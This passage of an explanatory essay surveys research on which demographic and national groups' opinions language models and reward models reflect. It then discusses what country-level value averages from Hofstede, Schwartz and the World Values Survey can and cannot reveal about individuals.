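*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used Pew Research Center opinion polls to compare nine models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. Models without human feedback were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models trained with human feedback had moved towards liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One of them put more than 99% of its probability on approving of President Biden, at a time when the public was divided. This resembles the amplification by reinforcement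 learning described earlier. But OpenAI also gave its judges instructions, so we can't tell from this result whether the shift came from the judges' own opinions.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic compared answers from one of the company's models with those of people in many countries. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from a given country made its answers more like those of people there, though sometimes because it used stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

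### What recent audits find

All of those models are long out of date, but the pattern has outlived them. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, against the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024. The survey covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked each model each question 20 times, in English, and took its most frequent answer. They then scored how close that answer was to each person's:

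$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{|\text{person's answer} - \text{model's answer}|}{\text{number of possible answers}}$$

A person's overall score for a model is their average score on the questions that every model answered. The ten models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. The researchers mainly wanted to know which people scored above or below a model's average, and this pattern was similar across the ten models. The table gives the average gaps.

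| Better-matched group | Worse-matched group | Gap in alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| People in Sweden | People in Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People struggling most | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

On a question with five possible answers, the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is a little under half a step, and the income gap is about a fifth of a step. Alignment also rose with education, with a noticeable jump at doctoral level, and was higher for people in white-collar jobs. It was lower for religious people and for those who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority. But people on farms and in the countryside matched the models better than people in big cities did, so the models' answers don't consistently resemble those of urban professionals.

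Differences in social make-up, such as some countries having more graduates or more wealthy people, explain little of the gaps between countries. Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had approximately the same mix on 15 social variables, including education, income, occupation and religion, and the gaps hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Bulgarians were further from the models than Swedes of similar education, income and religion.

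The researchers also tried to predict each person's alignment score. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was about as much as all 15 social variables together, or more. Combining them explained more, between 28% and 43%. More than half of the variation in how well a model matches a person remains unexplained, although some of it must be noise in people's answers.

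The result depends on what counts as a value. Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 21 questions that measure Schwartz's basic values, in which respondents say how similar they are to an imaginary person. Country then explained much less for most models. The full set also covers more concrete political and social issues, and the researchers suggest that answers to those questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. They also suspect that some of the gaps come from questions about gender equality and homosexuality, where most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. A developer may well have chosen those answers deliberately, in which case they reflect a norm the company adopted rather than a badly drawn sample of judges.

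Asking in English might also favour some countries. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) therefore asked GPT-4o mini, an older model, moral questions in the languages that survey teams had used in each country. Its judgements changed with the language, but they still matched people's views best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model's answers also differed less between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries than the survey answers did. Durmus and colleagues had likewise found that translating questions into a language does not make up for a model's lack of knowledge about what its speakers think.

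These audits test finished models, whose answers depend on their pretraining text and developers' rules as well as on preference data. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) got closer to the preference data by testing seven open reward models directly. Elle had each model score every possible answer to multiple-choice questions, then converted the scores into percentages with the same exponential formula that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Elle compared the resulting distribution of opinion for each model with the distribution in each demographic group.

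How well a reward model matched people depended mostly on which model it was. Compared with everyone in the PRISM dataset (described below), the models scored between 0.73 and 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the models tended to match the same groups better. When each model's ranking ordered the groups in the American polling data by how well it matched them, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. The correlation reached 0.91 for income groups, but was 0.42 for education and close to zero for US citizenship.

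The best-matched groups included people in the American South and people with less formal education, whereas finished chatbots tend to match the well educated. The method may be partly responsible. When a reward model gives every option about the same score, the method treats this as an even split, which most resembles the answers of whichever group is most divided. This is only a conjecture, but it would also explain why groups with extreme political views, whose members tend to agree with one another, were among the worst matched. Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to answer for, but this made almost no difference. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is better evidence that reward models can favour some groups than of which groups current models favour.

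### Who the judges are

Companies rarely publish details of the people who supply their preference data. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper is an exception. Of the 19 contractors who answered its demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Yet Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models of that period leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans.

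These facts are compatible if young graduates in Manila and Boston share many opinions. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues make a similar point about psychology studies, where recruiting through universities in many countries can produce participants with similar status and schooling. OpenAI's instructions and its screening of the contractors may also have made their judgements more alike. Hiring people from more countries does little to widen the range of preferences in the data if the company then asks them all to apply the same standard.

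To isolate the effect of judges' backgrounds, researchers need to train models that differ only in who judged. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), with 1,095 people from the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. In a regression that controlled for other characteristics, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

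The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train seven small and medium-sized language models on ratings from one group at a time, with equal amounts of data for the groups being compared. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' answers.

| Trained on ratings from | Compared with | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
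| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant, and Ali and colleagues describe them as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. So the make-up of the judges affected the trained model, though modestly in this experiment. The differences don't show that White or liberal judges produce better models, because GPT-4o mini scores the models by its own standard. If Black participants find more answers emotionally aware, a model trained on their ratings learns their standard, and GPT-4o mini then scores it by a different one.

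How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whom they asked. Training reduced toxicity by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.158 when they replaced the ratings of each answer with a majority vote, and by 0.039 when they kept only answers on which all raters agreed. The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Some of this may be because voting leaves fewer ratings to train on. But averaging also leaves only one rating per answer, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

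### Widening the pool

In 2024, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released PRISM, a public dataset meant to represent more people. It contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and includes samples built to match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Unlike ordinary preference data, it links each person's ratings to a survey of their background and what they want from a chatbot, so other researchers can check who preferred what. But the participants were online workers, nearly all of whom wrote in English, and there were only 20 per country on average, which is too few to estimate most national averages with any confidence.

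Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, covers fewer countries in greater depth. It contains almost 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, many of them in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues, who built it, first ran a study of 15,000 people in the same five countries. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models did.

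The range of preferences in a dataset depends on the answers offered as well as the people choosing between them. If a model offers four versions of the same answer, a judge who wants something else can't say so, and she will appear in the data to agree with everyone else. Recruitment can't solve this problem, so Zhang and colleagues had a model write several deliberately different answers for people to choose from.

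Developers also have to decide whom a sample should represent. Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight countries by population, because the largest would have driven the results. Weighting a worldwide sample by population would give India and China together about a third of the influence, while weighting countries equally would give Iceland as much as either. A company might reasonably prefer to represent its own users, or the people affected by its system's answers. Developers can't choose between these options on statistical grounds, and a less WEIRD average isn't necessarily better, for example if it shows less support for human rights.

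### A representative sample still produces an average

Suppose a developer settles all this and recruits a perfect sample. The system then learns the right average, but individual people may still be a long way from it. If everyone gets the same answer, two sources of error add up exactly. Let $x_i$ be what person *i* wants, μ the true average of the population, and $\hat{m}$ the average that the system learns from its judges. Then

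$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(x_i-\hat{m})^2}_{\text{average squared error}} = \underbrace{(\hat{m}-\mu)^2}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)^2}_{\text{aggregation error}}$$

A better sample reduces sampling error, which comes from learning the wrong average because of biased recruitment or chance. It does not reduce aggregation error, which comes from giving one answer to people who want different things.

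Suppose that, on the earlier scale from 0 to 10 for how many caveats people want, the true average is 5, the standard deviation is 2.5, and the judges' average is 4. The average squared error is 1 + 6.25 = 7.25, so the typical error is 2.7 points. A perfect sample would reduce this to 2.5 points, only 7% less. If the judges' average were 1 instead, the typical error would be 4.7 points, and a perfect sample would nearly halve it. Better sampling therefore helps most when the current judges differ greatly from the population and people in the population are fairly similar to one another.

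Reward models learn rankings rather than simple means, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly, but both kinds of error do. In the Pell Grant example, surveying every customer would have eliminated sampling error, but the chatbot would still have left out the information that low-income students needed. Training on a narrower group doesn't help much either if its members disagree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each of their groups and found values from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained only on women's ratings therefore still averages over women who disagree with one another.

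Audits can also miss aggregation error. On a question with answers from 1 to 5, half of the people might choose 1 and half might choose 5. Under Wightman and colleagues' formula, a model that answers 1 would score 1.0 with the first half and 0.2 with the second, for an average of 0.6. A model that answers 3 would score 0.6 with everyone, although nobody chose 3. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average alignment of the ten models and was one of two that tended to answer near the middle of the scale.

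## What does a group's average value score measure?

Psychologists have compared countries by their average value scores for more than 40 years, even though a country's average can be an answer that nobody there gave. Most of them treat the average as a measurement of the society, like its murder rate, and not as a description of a typical person.

### How researchers build country scores

Geert Hofstede analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires completed by IBM employees in 40 countries. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, he recalls that he struggled for a long time to analyse the answers person by person, then found that they made much more sense when he compared countries' mean answers. He looked for questions whose means were correlated across countries and combined them into dimensions such as power distance, which concerns how a society deals with inequality.

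IBM employees are not a cross-section of any country. Hofstede (2002) replied to this criticism in *Dimensions do not exist* that he was measuring differences between countries, for which matched samples are enough. If IBM's staff in Sweden and Japan differ from their compatriots in the same way, subtracting one country's mean from the other's cancels the bias. But then a country's score means little on its own and isn't an estimate of what its citizens value.

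The political scientist Ronald Inglehart found two main dimensions in national averages from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. According to *Exploring the Unknown*, they accounted for over half of the cross-national variance in more than 20 variables, and they reappeared when Inglehart and a colleague added 23 countries. Cross-national variance covers only differences between national averages, not differences among people within a country, so this result doesn't mean that two dimensions explain half of how individuals differ.

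Schwartz asks people to rate the importance of values and averages the ratings by country. He uses the averages to place countries on three contrasts between cultural orientations: autonomy versus embeddedness in a group, egalitarianism versus hierarchy, and harmony versus mastery. His separate theory of individuals has ten basic values, such as security and achievement. In his chapter *Values*, he calls individual values an aspect of personality and describes cultural orientations as norms that underlie and justify a society's institutions.

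The three systems overlap. Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) argue that individualism and self-expression values capture the same difference between countries, and that Schwartz's autonomy is a similar idea. Country scores also predict things outside the surveys. Hofstede counts more than 400 significant correlations with other national data, including one between power distance and income inequality. Inglehart and Welzel, in *Changing Mass Priorities*, report that certain national attitudes are as stable as standard social indicators and about as good at predicting democracy. The averages measure something about countries, although national wealth may explain many of the correlations.

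### Schwartz's defence of averaging

Members of a society mostly don't agree in their values, which vary far more within countries than between them. This conflicts with the view that culture consists of values that a society's members share. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more consensus than disagreement between countries, which they took to refute strong claims that culture determines people's values. Some researchers respond to the variation within countries by checking for agreement before they average. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011), for example, tested whether business professionals within each society agreed enough for their ratings to represent the country.

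Schwartz gave a different answer in 2014, when he dropped the requirement that people share their culture's values. He redefined culture as a latent construct, a system of norms outside individuals that researchers cannot observe and have to infer from its effects. People experience it as steady pressure from what schools reward, what laws permit and what neighbours expect. This pressure pushes the values of everyone in a country in roughly the same direction, but temperament, upbringing, occupation and experience push different people in different directions and usually matter more.

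Schwartz compares each person to one question on an aptitude test. A pupil's answer to one question depends partly on her ability and largely on accidents, such as whether she knows a certain word. One question is therefore a poor indicator of ability, but the total over many questions is a good one because the accidents cancel out. Likewise, each person is a poor indicator of the culture, but averaging over many people cancels out the personal influences and leaves the influence of the culture they share.

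The standard formula for the reliability of a longer test shows how well this can work. If ρ is the ICC and a researcher averages *n* people in each country, the share of variation in the averages that reflects stable differences between countries is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the ICC is 0.05. The reliability of a country's average is then 0.05 with one person per country, 0.91 with 200, and 0.99 with 1,500. Yet using that average to predict one person's score would reduce the typical error by only 2.5%, no matter how many people the researcher surveyed.

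So on Schwartz's view, an average can describe a society very well even when it describes the society's members very badly. Disagreement among members doesn't invalidate the score, but the score's precision doesn't justify applying it to an individual.

The argument that a group's average score measures its culture depends on everything else cancelling out. But averaging keeps whatever the group's members share, which can include the effects of a recession or a clumsy translation of the questionnaire. Researchers need other evidence that the average reflects norms before they call it "culture".

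### Personal values and perceived expectations

If the average reflects norms, it should track what people think their society expects of them. *What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?* (Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) reports data on this from 1,456 students in eight countries. The students rated how important each of about 22 values was to them, and whether society expected them to strive for it or left them free to choose. For both kinds of rating, the researchers subtracted each student's score for conservation values, such as tradition, from their score for openness to change. They used two versions of the questionnaire, each with different values and different students. The table shows how strongly personal importance correlated with perceived expectation.

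| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Across individuals | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Across countries | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A student's view of what society expected barely predicted her own values. But in countries where the average student gave more weight to openness, the average student also felt more expected to be open.

The researchers also asked the students how wrong they considered abortion, divorce, euthanasia, prostitution and suicide. A country's average on either rating helped to predict how strict its students were, even after allowing for each student's personal values, but a student's own perception of what society expected did not help. This fits Schwartz's argument, since individual perceptions of a norm may be too noisy to predict much unless they are averaged.

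With only eight countries, however, a correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. The same students also supplied both averages, so a local habit of answering could have affected both. Still, the study gives developers a reason for caution, because averaging what people say about themselves may produce a result closer to the local norm than to what any of those people personally wants. Whether a system should follow the norm is a separate question.

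### The ecological fallacy

Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* is the best-known warning against reading group data as facts about individuals. Robinson used the 1930 United States census to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth, first across individuals, then across states and the Census Bureau's nine regions, based on the percentages for each.

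| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black Americans aged ten or over were illiterate, against 3% of white Americans. Anyone who applied the group-level correlation of 0.946 to individuals would have thought that race almost determined literacy, when 84% of Black Americans could read and write. For immigrants, the group-level correlation has the wrong sign. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country (10% against 3%), but states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. This was because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was better educated.

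Robinson also worked out how the correlations are related. Rearranged, his equation is

$$r = \eta_X\eta_Y\, r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here *r* is the correlation across all individuals, $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation across group averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the average correlation inside groups. Each η² is the share of one variable's variance that lies between groups. If that share is 10% for both variables, the group-level correlation has a weight of 0.1 in *r*. Two values could then correlate at 0.9 across countries and −0.1 within them, yet be uncorrelated across individuals.

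Hofstede warns that the questions behind his dimensions correlate across nations but usually not across people, and that the relationship can even reverse. A country's individualism score may therefore not be even a rough estimate of a citizen's individualism, because the questions that make up the score may not form a single trait in a person.

Schwartz's values are structured more similarly across individuals and countries. Using data from up to 66 countries, Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010), in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, mapped the values so that those that go together lie close together. They compared maps based on differences between individuals with maps based on differences between countries. After they rotated and resized the maps to fit, the maps were substantially similar but not identical. Some of the mismatch was due to the limited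 number of countries and to a few values that changed position. The similarity makes it more reasonable to use the same concepts for people and countries.

### When group data do reveal something about individuals

Researchers often have only group data, so they have looked for conditions that make the inference sound. Suppose a developer knows how many caveats people want on average in each country, and what share of each population is over 65, but has no data on individuals. For country *g*,

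$$\bar{y}_g = x_g\,B_{g,\text{older}} + (1-x_g)\,B_{g,\text{younger}}$$

where $x_g$ is the share of older people and the *B*s are the unknown averages for the two age groups. Each country supplies one equation with two unknowns. But suppose older people want 6 on average everywhere, and younger people want 4.5. A country with 10% older people then averages 4.65 and one with 30% averages 4.95. A straight line through such points reaches 6 at a share of 100%, which is the right answer for older people.

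The line gives the right answer if the average preference in each age group doesn't depend on how many older people live in the country, or on the country's size. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, prove that this independence only has to hold among countries that are alike on the characteristics the researcher controls for, such as income. They call this weaker condition coarsening at random.

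The condition failed in the 1968 presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist George Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations, so a straight line fitted to the county results would suggest that Black voters favoured him. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters said they had voted for him. His white support was strongest in the counties where more Black people lived. Controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860 would make the condition more plausible, but that share is so closely correlated with the later Black share that the estimate would become very unstable.

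Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested the usual methods on real elections where they knew the true answers. All the methods tended to overestimate how far racial groups differed in their votes, and to underestimate how many people voted for different parties for different offices. Even when the inference succeeds, it gives only the average for a category of people. The developer could learn that people over 65 want 6 on average, but not that Rosa wants 2.

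### One value, different actions

A value rating also doesn't show what a person wants done about the value. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, mostly students, to describe situations in which particular values mattered. They expected people in the three countries to understand the values similarly but to think of different examples.

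Some answers fitted this. For protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of Indians. For creativity, 57% of British participants mentioned art, compared with 6% of Indians. But these were the only two differences of more than 50 percentage points. Answers varied so much within each country that few examples came from even half the participants. The evidence from India is weak, because the Indian students wrote in English and the researchers struggled to interpret some of their responses.

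In a second study, Hanel and colleagues asked Brazilian and British students, but no Indian students, to match examples to values. For 86 of 137 examples, both groups clearly favoured the value that the example came from, so they mostly understood the abstract values in the same way. In one of a few striking exceptions, 83% of the British students said that living your own life and not following the crowd promotes freedom, while 84% of the Brazilians said it promotes self-discipline.

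This limits how far value surveys can help train a chatbot, because users judge particular answers, not abstract ideals. Two countries with the same average score for freedom could prefer different advice for a teenager who wants to leave the family business, and so could two neighbours with the same score.

### Problems that larger samples don't solve

Comparing averages makes sense only if people in different countries use the questions in the same way. One obstacle is response style, such as a habit of choosing high numbers. Vauclair and colleagues found that students who gave high ratings to values in general also rated the moral issues as more wrong, which may partly reflect this habit.

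Schwartz's usual correction is to subtract each person's mean rating across all values from each of that person's ratings. Someone who rates three values 7, 6 and 5 then gets the same scores as someone who rates them 5, 4 and 3. The correction removes an error if the second person merely uses lower numbers, but it removes a real difference if she cares less about all three values. Witte and colleagues (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, concede that critics have convincingly shown that mean ratings carry real information. They keep the correction because, like Schwartz, they want to study how people trade values off against each other. Corrected scores therefore show priorities, but not whether one country holds all its values more strongly than another.

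Reference-group effects are harder to correct. People tend to judge themselves against those around them, so a woman who is punctual by world standards may rate herself as only moderately punctual if everyone she knows is never late. When most people do this, national averages understate or hide real differences between countries. Subtracting her mean rating across all items doesn't help, because the comparison distorts her answer about punctuality, not her answers in general.

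Questions may also mean different things in different countries. A simple model of a person's answer is

$$\text{answer} = \tau_g + \lambda_g v + \text{error}$$

where *v* is how much the person really holds the value, $\lambda_g$ is how strongly answers in country *g* depend on it, and $\tau_g$ is a starting level for that country. Measurement invariance means that these numbers are the same everywhere. If only λ is the same (metric invariance), researchers can compare how values relate to other things in each country. To compare averages, they also need τ to be the same (scalar invariance). Suppose the word for "obedience" sounds more attractive in one language and raises every answer by half a point. That country's average will be half a point too high, whether 100 people answer or a million.

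Vauclair and colleagues checked their scale of moral attitudes for metric invariance, which supports comparing correlations between countries but is not enough to rank the eight countries by how strict their students were.

### Distributions instead of averages

Witte and colleagues agree with Schwartz that culture is something external to individuals, but they reject the average as a way to measure it. Test designers average items only if the items correlate positively, they point out, whereas the priorities of two people in one country can be unrelated or opposed. If one person puts excitement first and security last, and another does the reverse, their average is a flat profile that fits neither. They propose counting how many people have each kind of profile:

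1. Score each person on Schwartz's ten basic values, and subtract the person's mean.
2. Compare the scores with ten ideal profiles, one for each value. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Someone who puts stimulation first should therefore put hedonism and self-direction next, and security, tradition and conformity last.
3. Assign the person to the profile with the highest correlation, provided that it is at least 0.5. Otherwise, leave the person unclassified.
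4. Calculate the percentage of people of each type in each country.

They applied this to more than 92,000 responses to the European Social Survey from 30 countries. In Finland, 32% of people had a universalism profile, which gives priority to the welfare of all people and nature, compared with 2% in Lithuania. No more than 1.9% of people in any country had a power profile. About 30% of people overall fitted none of the ten types, and this share ranged from 19% in Sweden to 54% in Israel. A table of national averages would not show that more than half of Israel's respondents lack the pattern of priorities that Schwartz's theory predicts.

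The method also has weaknesses. The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since roughly a third of people would reach it with at least one profile if their ten scores were pure noise. To compare countries, Witte and colleagues also convert the percentages into ranks and summarise each country with two numbers, which again discards much of the distribution. Those two numbers correlate at −0.92 across countries, so the second adds little.

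Their objection also doesn't defeat Schwartz's argument. An average can reliably distinguish countries as long as some of the variation lies between them, even if people within each country have opposed priorities. The objection is much stronger against treating the average profile as a typical citizen's outlook, or building a system to suit that citizen. For example, two countries can both average 5 on the scale for caveats even if nearly everyone in one wants about 5 and nobody in the other does.

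## How much do members of the same group differ?

The more a country's people differ from one another, the less well the country's average describes them. Researchers have measured these differences for hundreds of survey questions. Most of the variation is usually within countries, but the share varies a great deal by topic.

### Values across countries

Fischer and Schwartz drew their conclusion about worldwide consensus from three datasets, each of which measures values in its own way.

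| Questionnaire | People | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 41,968 students and teachers | 67 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 42,359 people in representative samples | 19, all in Europe |
| World Values Survey | 84,887 people in representative samples | 62 |

People almost everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence highly, and largely agreed about them. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for shared cultural values. Fischer and Schwartz tested whether reference-group effects or response styles could explain these results, and rejected both explanations. Schwartz later responded to such findings by redefining culture, as described above.

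*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's cultural dimensions or similar ones. Across 32 countries and regions, country explained 16% to 21% of the variation, depending on the dimension. The paper concludes that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries.

That figure probably understates how much individuals differ. Each of Taras and colleagues' data points is the average of a whole sample, such as a group of managers or students, and averaging removes most of the differences between the people in it. If the variance is 4 between countries, 16 between samples from the same country, and 80 between people in the same sample, country explains 4% of the variation between individuals. But averaging over 100 people per sample reduces the 80 to 0.8, so country explains 4/(4 + 16 + 0.8), or 19%, of the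 variation between sample averages.

These numbers are invented, but the real ones may be close. Taras and colleagues note that Hofstede calculated that country accounted for only 4.2% of the variation in answers to his survey, and that Gerhart and Fang put it at 1% to 7% when they reanalysed his data. Hofstede's respondents all worked for IBM, though, and may have differed less from country to country than the general public does.

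### The share depends on the topic

Country averages can describe more than basic values. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each of 243 questions in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. They had 20 people sort the suitable questions into topics, and averaged the ICCs for each topic. The last column of the table shows how much knowing a person's country would reduce the typical error in predicting their answer.

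| Topic | Variation explained by country | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 17% |
| Religion | 26% | 14% |
| Corruption | 17% | 9% |
| Migration | 17% | 9% |
| Economy | 13% | 7% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 5% |

Country explains more than three times as much of the variation in views on sexuality as in views on science. Even so, most of the variation on every topic lies within countries. Other studies also find large national differences in religion. According to Palikot and colleagues, country explained about 25% of the variation in how much people valued being devout in Fischer and Schwartz's data, and around 40% of the variation in religiosity in some studies.

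The order of topics hardly changed when the researchers grouped people into seven cultural zones, 791 regions or 3,524 towns instead of countries. It changed more when they added a European survey, which brought the total to 88 countries and gave Western ones more weight. The new results correlated with the original ones at only 0.60. An intraclass correlation (ICC) depends on which groups are in the sample, so the 31% for opinions about sex could differ with another set of countries.

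Palikot and colleagues suggest several reasons why topics differ. For example, people everywhere may value family because all children need someone to look after them, whereas societies can have very different sexual norms and still raise children. But the researchers came up with these explanations after seeing the results, and concede that none fits every topic.

A low ICC can occur whether people mostly agree or mostly disagree. Country explains very little of the variation in how important people consider family, because nearly everyone seems to consider it important. Country would also explain very little on a question that divided every country evenly. A worldwide average would predict almost anyone's view of family well and almost anyone's answer to the divisive question badly, and knowing the person's country would barely improve either prediction.

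The usefulness of a group average therefore depends on the topic. A developer who knows only a user's country has some reason to take it into account in conversations about sex or religion, but much less reason in ones about science. But these surveys measure attitudes, and people's preferences between a chatbot's answers may not follow the same pattern.

### From shares of variation to predictions

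The reductions in error in the table are smaller than the shares of variation because variance is measured in squared units. If we guess the overall average for everyone, our average squared error is the total variance. If we guess each person's country average instead, only the variance within countries remains. Taking square roots gives the typical error in the original units:

$$\frac{\text{typical error using country averages}}{\text{typical error using the overall average}} = \sqrt{1-\text{ICC}}$$

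On the earlier scale from 0 to 10 for how many caveats people want, the standard deviation is 2.5, so guessing the overall average gives a typical error of 2.5 points. If country explains 15% of the variation, guessing the country average reduces the error to 2.3 points, about 8%. If country explains 31%, the error falls to 2.1 points, about 17%. Country would have to explain 75% of the variation to halve the error, and no topic in the World Values Survey analysis comes close.

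Comparing two people makes the same point. Suppose people want 5 caveats on average in one country and 6 in another, and the standard deviation within each country is 2. The averages are then half a standard deviation apart, which psychologists conventionally call a medium-sized difference. If answers follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person from the second country wants more caveats than a random person from the first is

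$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 64\%$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Someone who assumed that the person from the second country wanted more caveats would be wrong 36% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For countries picked at random, the average chance of being right would be about 60% on a topic where country explains 9% of the variation, and 69% where it explains 31%.

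Modest differences between averages can still matter to a developer who serves whole populations. In the same example, about 7% of people in the first country want more than 8 caveats, compared with 16% in the second. If a chatbot gave everyone few caveats, the share of people left badly dissatisfied would be more than twice as high in the second country, even though country only weakly predicts what any one person wants.

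### How much groups overlap

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, argue that psychologists exaggerate differences between groups because they report averages and leave out how far the groups overlap. They calculated the overlap for every pair of 60 countries on 22 measures of values, trust and moral attitudes, using World Values Survey data from 86,272 people. If two groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, and their averages are *d* standard deviations apart, then

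$$\text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi(-d/2)$$

For example, Yemenis trust science more than Americans do, by about half a standard deviation. The difference is highly statistically significant, yet the two distributions overlap by 80%.

Countries overlapped by 84% on average. The average overlap was about 90% between religious denominations, 96% between income groups, between levels of education and between age groups, and 97% between women and men.

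These averages hide some very large differences. People rated how justifiable they found abortion, homosexuality and similar matters on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 1.6 in Pakistan and 6.7 in the Netherlands, and the two countries' answers overlapped by only 6%. Given one person from each country, guessing that the Dutch person was more permissive would nearly always be right. Age groups also differed sharply on one value, excitement and adventure. People born in 1946 or earlier overlapped by only 65% with people born after 1990.

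High overlap figures make countries sound more alike than they are. An overlap of 80% corresponds to the half-standard-deviation gap in the caveats example, where a person from the higher-scoring country scores higher than a person from the other country 64% of the time. An average overlap of 84% is roughly what we would expect if country explained 11% of the variation, which is within the range that Palikot and colleagues found. The results of the two studies are therefore similar, even though they leave different impressions.

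Hanel and colleagues showed 291 people graphs of two invented groups and asked how similar the groups were, from 0 to 100. When the true overlap was 80%, people who saw two overlapping curves rated the similarity at 78 on average, while people who saw a bar chart of the two averages rated it at 65. So a developer who looks only at a chart of national averages may well overestimate how much nationality reveals about a user.

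### How measurement error affects the ICC

Some of the variation within countries comes from the misreadings and passing moods mentioned earlier, not from real disagreement. Wilms, Lanwehr and Kastenmüller (2020) prove in *Do We Overestimate the Within-Variability?* that such random errors make the ICC too low. The errors increase the variance within groups but not the estimated variance between groups, because they tend to cancel out in group averages and the standard calculation corrects for what remains.

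Researchers can undo the effect if they know how reliable the measure is. Let α be the share of the observed variance within groups that reflects real differences between people. Then

$$\text{corrected ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \alpha\,\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the observed variance, errors included. Wilms and colleagues give the example of a study of group therapy in which group membership explained 6% of the variation in patients' outcomes. The corrected figure is 7% if the reliability is 0.9, and 8% if it is 0.7.

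The correction could be much larger for the World Values Survey, because answers to single questions are often unreliable. The table applies the formula to two of the topics above, using assumed reliabilities because the real ones are not known for these questions.

| Topic | Observed | Corrected, reliability 0.7 | Corrected, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 39% | 47% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 12% | 17% |

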